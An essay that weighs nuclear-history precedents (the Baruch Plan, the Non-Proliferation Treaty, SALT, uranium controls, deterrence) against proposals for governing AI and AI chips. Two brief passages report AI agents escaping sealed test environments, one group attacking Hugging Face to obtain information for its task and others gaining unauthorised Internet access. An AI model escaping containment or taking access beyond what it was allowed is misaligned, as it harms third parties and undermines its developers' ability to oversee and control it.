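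The argument-from-example test limits what the word "unprecedented" can show. Calling AI unprecedented doesn't refute the claim that governments have held back a valuable technology for decades, because they have. It may weaken the claim that they usually can, but only if the new feature affects how restrictions work. AI Impacts mentions one such feature. Anyone can see fairly early that a company is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre that is training an AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine. AI's lack of DNA, by contrast, has no obvious effect on inspection.

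Restraint like that on nuclear power might not keep people safe from AI. For someone who worries about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing most plants from being built prevents most of the harm. But as AI Impacts points out, a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, governments could restrict AI as successfully as they restricted nuclear power and still leave people in danger.

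## Does nuclear arms control show that AI can be governed internationally?

Nuclear power is a precedent for countries restraining themselves, but people who want mutual restraint usually cite nuclear weapons. Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and presidential hopeful, has called for an international AI treaty with inspections. According to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), Khanna explicitly models the treaty on the arms deals between the United States and the Soviet Union.

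Those deals came after a quarter century of failed and partial attempts, and people now draw lessons from the failures as well as the successes.

### From the Baruch Plan to nine nuclear powers

In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department finished a plan for controlling nuclear weapons, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The advisers concluded that ordinary inspections would not stop the weapons from spreading. They proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onward, and that the United States give up its bombs once the controls were in place. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement would have relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, so the plan depended on Soviet cooperation.

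President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher by adding certain punishment for countries that broke the rules, which no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before inspections began, while Baruch wanted the inspections first. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, describes the offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that the United States would disarm later. The two sides negotiated until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

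Later schemes were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they aren't diverting material to weapons, but it does not own any mines. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and got access to civilian technology in return. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to the first limits on their long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

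In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them now. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the poor state of the treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document at their review conference that year.

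### What people want this history to prove

People draw at least four claims from these events, each with a modest version and a stronger one.

| Nuclear case | What it establishes | What people want to conclude | Difference that seems to matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Bitter rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology | The United States and China would agree to limit AI | AI is useful across the economy, so limits cost more |
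| The atomic energy agency | An international body can inspect sensitive sites in many countries | A similar body could inspect AI developers | AI may have no ingredient as scarce as plutonium |
| The plans of 1946 | Governments can seriously consider giving up a powerful technology | They would consider it for AI | AI has had no Hiroshima |
| Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan | An offer that looks lopsided can fail | Lopsided offers on AI will fail | None of the usual ones |

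No difference between AI and the bomb threatens the second column, because those things happened. The arguments worth having are about the third.

### Would rivals agree to limit AI?

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. It says the SALT treaties didn't fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but prepared the way for later treaties that went further.

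Nuclear missiles have no commercial use, so the superpowers could cap them without hurting their civilian economies, but a cap on AI could hold back much of the economy. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that a country that falls behind in AI could lose its global primacy rather than just one industry. This difference is relevant because both sides would give up more by agreeing to limit AI. It matters much less for narrow agreements. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which didn't slow either country's growth. Perry World House thinks there might be more room for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

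The superpowers also tended to agree on whatever they could check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the talks on a complete nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the two sides disagreed mainly about the number of inspections on Soviet territory. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which are the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes. Someone who cites the test ban as a success should therefore expect an AI treaty to leave out whatever is hard to verify, even if it is dangerous.

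Lee is nonetheless hopeful. In Lee's account, the United States and the Soviet Union raced until it became clear that nuclear weapons could destroy them both, and then began to cooperate. Lee's example is the founding of the atomic energy agency, a slightly odd choice because the agency did not limit either superpower's arsenal. But in the study of the Baruch Plan that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

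If a shared sense of danger produced these agreements, it matters a great deal that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by historians at RWTH Aachen, argues that the future of nuclear energy looked just as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order. This is partly right. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb, and it needed four. But after August 1945 it was clear that one bomb could destroy a city, whereas people still dispute whether AI could cause a disaster on that scale.

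Governments might not need to settle that dispute, because they can want the same limit for different reasons. Lee points out that China's leaders would have strong reasons to control an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation, whatever they thought about human extinction. But governments with different reasons for a limit may disagree about where to draw it.

### Does it matter that companies build AI?

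American negotiators could make promises about missiles because their government owned the missiles. A president who signed an AI treaty would also have to make private companies obey it. This may be why LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

Private ownership, however, does not by itself rule out inspections. Private companies own most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. A critic would need to name a more specific difference between AI and nuclear power, such as AI companies' fear that inspectors would leak their trade secrets to competitors.

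Some writers treat private ownership as the problem to solve. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder points out that no government lets a company own or sell nuclear weapons, yet companies are building a technology that one of their own chief executives compares to weaponisable nuclear material. This is an argument about consistency rather than a forecast. Replying that companies build AI while states built the bomb doesn't answer it, because that difference is what Daalder objects to.

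A better reply is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a ban on private AI would deprive people of a great deal. The public loses nothing from a ban on private nuclear weapons, because a company that owned one would have no legitimate customers. Civilian nuclear technology is probably a fairer comparison, since companies can own reactors if they follow strict rules.

Rebecca Gibbons writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks) that private ownership also affects how widely the technology spreads, because AI companies depend on getting their models to as many users as possible, while nuclear-armed states guard their weapons closely. Accountability differs too. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, but is elected and can be impeached by Congress. The head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model and answers mainly to investors.

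Gibbons uses these differences to argue for more oversight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. If models can escape from their own developers, controlling them looks harder than keeping a warhead in a bunker. So a difference that strengthens the case for controlling AI can also be a reason to doubt that anyone will manage it.

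### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the non-proliferation model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against copying the nuclear system for AI. In their view, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is essentially an export cartel. A few countries control nuclear materials, supply them for civilian use and deny them to anyone who wants a bomb. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

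Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition. Horowitz and Kahn think that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a developer needs. Trained models are software, so people can copy them indefinitely, and companies often profit from making them widely available.

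This is a good objection because it identifies the feature that made the nuclear cartel work and gives reasons to think AI lacks it. But it applies only to cartels, and international control can take other forms. SALT was not a cartel, because both superpowers already had the weapons. An agency could also collect reports of accidents without controlling any scarce material.

Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear weapons have one important use, while AI has many. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they argue that more physics doctorates might too, and governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons. The comparison is a little unfair to their opponents, because a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, whereas a company can give millions of people access to the same model.

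They also argue that a country with one crude nuclear bomb is in a completely different strategic position from a country with none. AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, where having a better version helps but having a bad one changes little. This matters for a treaty because "do not build a bomb" is a fairly clear line, whereas an AI treaty would have to choose a level of capability to forbid, and countries would argue about the level.

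Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many people who want an AI treaty want it because they expect something like this, so for them the difference disappears in the case they care about most. Nuclear history can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what future AI will be like.

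### Different kinds of AI, different precedents

Horowitz and Kahn write about AI as a whole, while their opponents often mean only the most powerful systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separates these cases. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches the model of governance to the kind of AI:

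- A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor.
- A model like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but easy to get.
- The looser arrangements that grew up around the Internet may be enough for AI that poses minimal risks.

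Vermeer advises caution about copying the way governments handled encryption.

This is probably the best defence of the nuclear model, because it states the conditions under which the model would apply. It also narrows the dispute with Horowitz and Kahn, who mainly deny that AI meets the conditions about resources and physical assets. But a system can move from one category to another. Training a dangerous model might require a giant data centre this year and a much smaller one a few years later. A treaty based on the nuclear model could therefore stop fitting while it is still in force. Uranium enrichment has also become easier since 1968, but far more slowly.

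Horowitz and Kahn prefer other precedents, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN treaty on the law of the sea. These need testing as well. Countries follow common aviation standards partly because they want their airlines to land in other countries. A government that secretly trains a powerful military AI doesn't need that kind of access. The aviation model looks promising for AI products that companies sell abroad, but much less so for systems that a state keeps to itself.

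### Did nuclear arms control work?

The objections so far assume that nuclear control succeeded. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval carries in Russian translation, argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. Under the argument-from-example test, this challenges the example itself. If the treaties did not stop the spread of the bomb, they are not an example of treaties stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, and how closely AI resembles uranium no longer matters.

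The essay reviews the countries whose nuclear weapons programmes ended. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programmes under intense pressure from the United States, which offered security guarantees and market access and threatened to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, while Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which were determined to get the bomb and able to withstand pressure, all succeeded.

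Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives a similar explanation. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan in the 1970s, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to pay for a bomb. Most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided a bomb wasn't worth that sacrifice. The article still describes the non-proliferation system, despite its flaws, as a useful guide for AI and synthetic biology.

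A defender of the treaty can answer that it changed those incentives. Forgoing the bomb was easier for Sweden if it could expect its neighbours to do the same, and inspections gave it some reason to expect this. American pressure on Taiwan may also have been easier to justify because building a bomb would have broken the treaty. Both effects are plausible, but they would make the treaty one cause among several.

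Kennedy's forecast is also a poor measure of the treaty's success. It was a worried president's guess, made before the treaty existed, and nobody can check how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. The gap between 9 countries and 25 may exist partly because his forecast was too high.

This history changes which differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter. Washington could offer South Korea protection, which was the main thing a bomb would have provided. A substitute for AI is harder to think of, because countries want AI for economic growth as well as defence. One possibility is to share the benefits, as in a proposal Hatz describes called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate their own developers, share the gains from AI widely and restrict supplies to non-members. That might satisfy a country that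 wants better hospitals, but it would do less for China, which wants to match the United States and doesn't depend on American protection.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also questions whether arms control explains why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons went up to escort a US spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. An OpenAI paper on international security, which suggests the early Cold War may be the closest historical match for AI, also mentions harrowing close calls and "a great degree of luck".

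Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the system for preventing one works well. As a rough calculation, if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. Even with an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, it would have been about one in twenty. The record is therefore compatible with a system that worked very well and with one that was quite likely to fail. Someone who wants to copy the system for AI would need better evidence that it works.

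This weakens the claim that limits agreed between rivals would keep people safe, but not the claim that rivals can agree on limits, since SALT limited missiles whether or not it prevented a war.

### Would a radical proposal get a hearing now?

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the proposals for international control that scientists and officials made between 1944 and 1951. It concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may back a plan because it expects the other side to refuse, then blame that side for the failure.

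Hatz reports that the bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of international crisis drew serious attention to proposals that would normally have seemed naive. If so, it is highly relevant that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima.

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt, in meetings with each, to pursue international control. They rejected the idea and agreed to have him watched. Less than two years later, after Hiroshima, the US government took its own plan for international control to the United Nations. This fits the view that the bombing led the US to propose control, but the war had also ended by then and the bomb was no longer secret.

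OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the Internet, which gave governments some reason for alarm. These incidents have not caused large-scale harm, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that they are too ambiguous, and too remote from most people's lives, to create lasting political pressure on their own.

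But today's proposals are better evidence than the 1940s on whether radical ideas can be considered. A presidential hopeful has called for a treaty with inspections, so we don't need the examples of Bohr and Baruch to show that an American politician might do so. A formal offer from a government, like the one in 1946, would be much stronger evidence that such a treaty is politically possible. Even then, Baruch's experience suggests that the offer could be considered without leading to a treaty.

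### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

Boudreaux and colleagues blame the appearance of American dominance. ControlAI emphasises that countries did not want to give up sovereignty. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe add Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. A fairer offer might succeed if the problem was American dominance, but even a completely fair AI authority would fail if the obstacle was sovereignty.

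We can't tell from a single failure which cause was decisive, so each writer can choose the one that suits their proposal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides a little more evidence. It was also lopsided, letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons while requiring every other member to go without, yet nearly every country has joined. So offers that lock in a lead don't always fail, and they may not even usually fail.

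The treaty differed from Baruch's offer in at least one important way. In 1946 the Soviet Union was the country that the offer would have kept behind, and it expected to catch up. By 1968 it was among the countries with a lead to protect. Most of the countries without the bomb had no programme close to producing one, and they gained something if their neighbours also went without. Both cases fit a narrower lesson, that a lopsided offer is likely to fail if it depends on a rival that can soon close the gap.

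By that standard, the warning applies to AI if China expects to catch up. Lee, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. An offer that froze China's access to chips would therefore look much like Baruch's, while one that froze both countries roughly where they are might look more like SALT, because it would preserve a smaller lead.

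The suspicion that helped defeat the Baruch Plan is certainly present in AI governance too. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026 for NIPP, a US defence think tank, see this as an attempt to create a rival to the American and British institutes that test AI models. They may be right about China's motives. Whether or not they are, it's easy to imagine Chinese analysts reading an American proposal the same way.

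### Can a comparison be useful without close similarity?

The Baruch Plan is one of many nuclear cases in the works that Hatz reviewed. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports for English-language works that used nuclear history to give advice about AI. The 43 works fall into four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds that the comparison provides concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible, and that none of these requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

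The method is suited to studying how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it helps. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely enough, and works that made no recommendations about AI. Someone who looked briefly at nuclear history and decided it was irrelevant to AI would probably not have written a paper that qualified.

Hatz seems right about concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a race for patents. In their model, investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The result depends on the model's assumptions, which readers can examine without believing that AI is like plutonium. The nuclear concept was also useful because it didn't quite fit. Most of the researchers avoid calling AI development as a whole an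 arms race, because AI isn't a specific weapon.

A past failure is a warning for AI only if the same cause is present in AI. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. Sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Ding's findings therefore apply to AI only if sharing AI safety methods would also risk revealing such information. That might be true of a technique for securing a model against theft, but probably not of a published test for dangerous behaviour.

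To argue that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI, people need to know why the policy worked. If inspections succeeded because uranium is physical, AI's lack of a physical equivalent only undercuts the case for AI inspections. Critics who conclude that an atomic energy agency for AI is impossible therefore go too far.

### Nuclear models in late 2026

Nuclear models remain popular despite these criticisms. Khanna wants something like the superpower arms deals, and Lee cites the atomic energy agency as a precedent for an AI safety regime between the United States and China. The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. It also mentions Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who still favours an expert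 body with broad inspection powers.

These proposals rely on different parts of the nuclear record. Khanna's requires two rivals to accept limits on themselves, which SALT shows is possible. Belfield's requires the countries that make advanced chips to stay united and everyone else to accept their judgment about whose regulation is adequate. The better precedent for Belfield's proposal is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined but which failed to stop the most determined states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

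Perry World House thinks that rebuilding the treaties of the superpower era is unlikely to succeed even for nuclear weapons, because China's growing arsenal means there are now three major nuclear powers instead of two. It blames the loss of New START largely on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with both Russia and China. Two rivals did once agree to limits, but the expiry of New START is a reason to doubt that such limits survive the rise of a third power. An AI treaty between the United States and China could face this problem sooner, because a third country could catch up in less than 40 years and without its own uranium.

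## Are AI chips like uranium, and can rivals be deterred as in the Cold War?

In January 2026 the United States was moving to let Nvidia, the biggest designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that the government approved the sales in return for a 25 per cent fee.

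Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the comparison lunacy in April on a podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel then suggested enriched uranium, since it has both good and bad uses. Huang rejected that too, because a chip is something "that they can make themselves". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports another argument he made, at Stanford University. He said that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip on which most AI runs, and that he recommends them to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

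Both men have money at stake. Nvidia profits from the sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them.

### What each side has to show

Amodei's comparison seems to rest on the claim that a country should not sell a rival something that greatly increases the rival's power to do harm. Huang relies instead on the claim that refusing to sell does little good if the buyer can make a substitute.

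A billion people own graphics processors, but this hardly affects Amodei's claim because the danger comes from thousands of powerful chips working together. The US export rules of 2022 and 2023 made exceptions for consumer chips. One reader of Tom's Hardware compared a single GPU to 0.001 per cent of a bomb factory rather than to an atomic bomb.

Huang's point that China can make its own chips looks stronger, but North Korea also makes its own nuclear weapons, and few people would see that as a reason to sell it more. A court cannot distinguish an earlier case by a fact that both cases share, so domestic production alone does not distinguish chips from nuclear weapons. Huang has to show that China can make so many chips that Nvidia's sales would add little.

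The two sides disagree about how much computing power China has. Patel cited estimates that it has about a tenth of America's, and said that the founders of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, and that China has enough spare electricity to make up for worse chips by using more of them.

If the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, selling China another 10 would double China's total. If China had 50 units, the same sale would add only a fifth. Huang also said that America has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. If that were literally true, China would have at most one unit, and the sale would increase its total at least elevenfold. Huang's figure therefore supports Amodei's argument more than his own.

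Huang has a second argument, which the nuclear comparison doesn't address. He argues that if Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they will write software that works best on American hardware, and other countries will then buy that hardware. Patel answered that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China without stopping Chinese companies from making rival products. Huang said that switching chips is much harder than switching cars. This dispute is about the benefits of selling, so someone could agree with Huang about them and still think the danger was greater.

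In comparing AI chips to uranium, Patel said that Americans don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries, but countries regularly trade low-enriched uranium as fuel for power stations. Another reader of Tom's Hardware noted that the different grades of enrichment made Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" exports possible. The uranium precedent therefore supports selling a weaker grade under inspection rather than selling nothing.

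Huang's position is fairly close to this. He has said that China should not have Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips, as Tom's Hardware reported. But limiting the grade sold protects the seller less with chips than with uranium. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can look for the enrichment plant. A buyer of older chips can link more of them together, as Huang himself says, so a limit on the quality of chips would also need a limit on their number.

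### Uranium, chips and trained models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the most detailed case that governments can control chips, and also suggests the analogy with uranium. Its four reasons are that large collections of chips are easy to detect, their owners can keep other people from using them, regulators can count them and measure their performance, and very few companies can make them. TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML can build.

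Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these features. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers a computer adjusts during training, and anyone who has the weights can copy them.

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Depends on finite ore and on plants that few countries have | Depends on factories that few companies can build | Anyone with a copy can make another |
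| Detection | Gives off radiation | A single chip is easy to hide, but a huge data centre is not | Very difficult |
| Ordinary uses | Mainly electricity | Science, business and much else | Almost any work with information |
| What happens in use | A reactor gradually uses up its fuel, and a bomb works once | The chip works for years, on a limited amount at a time | Many copies can run at once, if there are enough chips |
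| Effect of better methods | A bomb still needs a certain minimum | The same result takes fewer chips | A smaller model can match an older, larger one |

Some of these differences make advanced chips easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, whereas advanced chipmaking depends heavily on TSMC. Chips also become outdated, while bomb-grade uranium stays dangerous for far longer than any government lasts. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two to two and a half years. A government that wants to keep up therefore has to keep buying, which gives sellers repeated chances to refuse.

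The difference in the last row is the most serious for anyone who wants to control AI as governments control fissile material. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years, it would take 625. The halving rate is invented, but Sastry and colleagues accept that developers can reach a given level of capability with less computing power each year, and that this makes AI somewhat harder to govern. They also accept that training may spread across many smaller sites.

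Their answer is that the most capable models will still need the most chips, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. This is a good answer if the danger comes from being ahead, as in a contest between two armies, but much weaker if a fixed level of ability is dangerous. A model that can help someone make a new pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better one appears, just as the bomb of 1945 could still destroy a city today. Some specialised models need little computing power even at first. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at this with much less computing power than a general model requires.

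Controlling chips could still give defenders time in such cases. Sastry and colleagues suggest using large, well-regulated computers to prepare defences before people whom nobody can regulate gain the same ability. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations early access to a model good at finding security flaws so that they could fix their software. Patel cited this example to argue for chip controls, since even a month's lead could be valuable if defenders use it well.

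### What a stolen copy gives the thief

A spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product, whereas the Soviet spies at Los Alamos took designs and ideas. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and test a bomb, which took until 1949.

This strengthens Toby Ord's warning that secrets will leak, because a leak would give the rival more. It also means that a ban on selling chips can't replace good security. Rivals have no need to steal a model once someone releases its weights, and Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes how cheaply such models spread.

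The thief would still need chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen, while a service with many users needs thousands. So a criminal gang could run a stolen model on a small scale without attracting much attention, but a state that wanted a million copies working on cyberattacks would need a great many chips. Chip controls are therefore much more relevant to large-scale use by a state than to small-scale use by a gang.

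The uranium comparison therefore works quite well for training and large-scale use, but badly for a single copy of an existing model. Anyone who compares AI chips to uranium should say which case they mean.

### Would inspectors know what the chips were doing?

A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. They thought that a determined government might hide a data centre underground, at considerable cost. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), however, concludes that frontier AI data centres are now too large to hide, because satellites can photograph them and their electricity use shows up on the grid. The paper recommends that governments also require owners to register any cluster above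 a certain size.

Inspectors who find a data center in a photograph still can't tell what the chips inside are doing. Nuclear inspectors can detect radiation, which comes from the material they care about. For AI, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done, and companies would worry about exposing their customers' data and their own trade secrets.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways round this. Countries could keep an international register of chips. Chips could store records that show whether a developer followed the rules without revealing the rest of its work. More drastically, a chip could stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence, or start a very large job only when several parties approved it. They compare this approval requirement to permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon alone.

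Militaries have accepted shared control over very dangerous equipment, but the comparison doesn't show that rivals would accept it from each other, because a country puts these locks on its own weapons and keeps the codes. A lock that let Beijing veto American training runs would give that control to a rival. Sastry and colleagues also warn that hackers could misuse a remote switch, and that anyone with a veto would gain enormous power.

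Even perfect records of training might miss some risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a trained model can become more capable when given more computing power to work through a problem. Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would cover neither. The 1963 test ban also had a gap, because it did not cover underground tests, but its negotiators knew about it.

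### Have the chip controls worked?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Huang called the policy a failure in 2025, saying it had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to move faster (Fortune, 2025).

China's chip industry has grown since the controls began, but that doesn't prove the controls caused the growth. As Sastry and colleagues note, China was trying to become independent of foreign chips long before 2022. To tell whether the policy backfired, we would have to know how Chinese companies would have done if they could have bought freely from Nvidia. They might have put less effort into making chips and still had more computing power.

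Smuggling is better evidence. Taiwan began its first criminal prosecution for smuggling AI chips in May 2026, after raiding 12 locations. This supports Horowitz and Kahn, who use smuggling to argue that chips are hard to control. But The Next Web (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 servers were selling in China for roughly a million dollars each, nearly twice the American list price. Nobody would pay double if smugglers could meet demand or if Huawei's servers were just as good. The controls seem to have made the best chips scarce in China without keeping them out.

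The effect of this scarcity is harder to judge. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. On the same day, the head of Google DeepMind put China's AI only months behind, as Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported. If both are right, a lead of years in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. A critic can argue that chips must therefore matter less to AI than uranium does to a bomb, since a country years behind in enrichment has no bomb at all, while a supporter can reply that there would be no lead without the controls.

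Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that controls on a technology like AI give the country that imposes them time before others catch up, and that what matters most is how it uses that time. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence so far. It also relies less on the nuclear precedent than Amodei's remark does, because a delay has some value even if the rival eventually catches up.

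### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

If China can't be kept from building advanced AI, perhaps each side could deter the other from using it to dominate. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this, called mutual assured AI malfunction. As Hatz describes it, they adapted the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, the infrastructure behind each rival's AI is vulnerable to attack, which could deter either from trying to get superintelligence alone. The rest of their strategy is to make America more competitive and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

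Here are the two mechanisms side by side.

| Step | Assured destruction | Assured malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What one side might do | Launch a nuclear attack | Try to build superintelligence first |
| What the other side must notice | Missiles, or the explosions | A project that is getting close |
| How it responds | Strikes back with the weapons that survive | Sabotages the project |
| When it must respond | Even after the attack | Before the project succeeds |
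| What the first side stands to lose | Its cities | Mainly its project |

The difference in the last row is important, despite the similar names. A country that starts a nuclear war risks losing far more than it could gain, whereas one that races to superintelligence and suffers sabotage may be only a little worse off than if it had never tried.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a country gains 3 by holding back, 100 by getting superintelligence first, and nothing if it races and is stopped by sabotage. If the sabotage works with probability k, racing is worth 100 × (1 − k), so holding back is better only if k is above 0.97.

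If the country instead loses 1,000 when an attempt fails, as it might from a nuclear reply, racing is worth 100 × (1 − k) − 1,000 × k, which falls below 3 once k is above about 0.09. Nuclear deterrence can work even if retaliation is unlikely, because retaliation would be so terrible. Deterrence by sabotage has to be much more reliable, and increasingly so as the prize becomes more decisive.

A defender of the scheme could reply that saboteurs don't have to succeed at the first attempt, because they could attack again whenever the project recovered. They could also threaten worse things than the loss of a data centre, but the scheme would then depend on Cold War-style deterrence and have the same dangers.

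#### Seeing the rival's progress

According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, Cold War ideas about stability are still useful for AI, but a country probably won't know when its rival is close to superintelligence. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft carried special paper filters that picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still didn't believe the test had happened, or didn't want to. The essay argues that the first superintelligence probably won't be detectable in a similar way. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in America, which suggests that a rival's progress is hard to judge even when the rival publishes its work.

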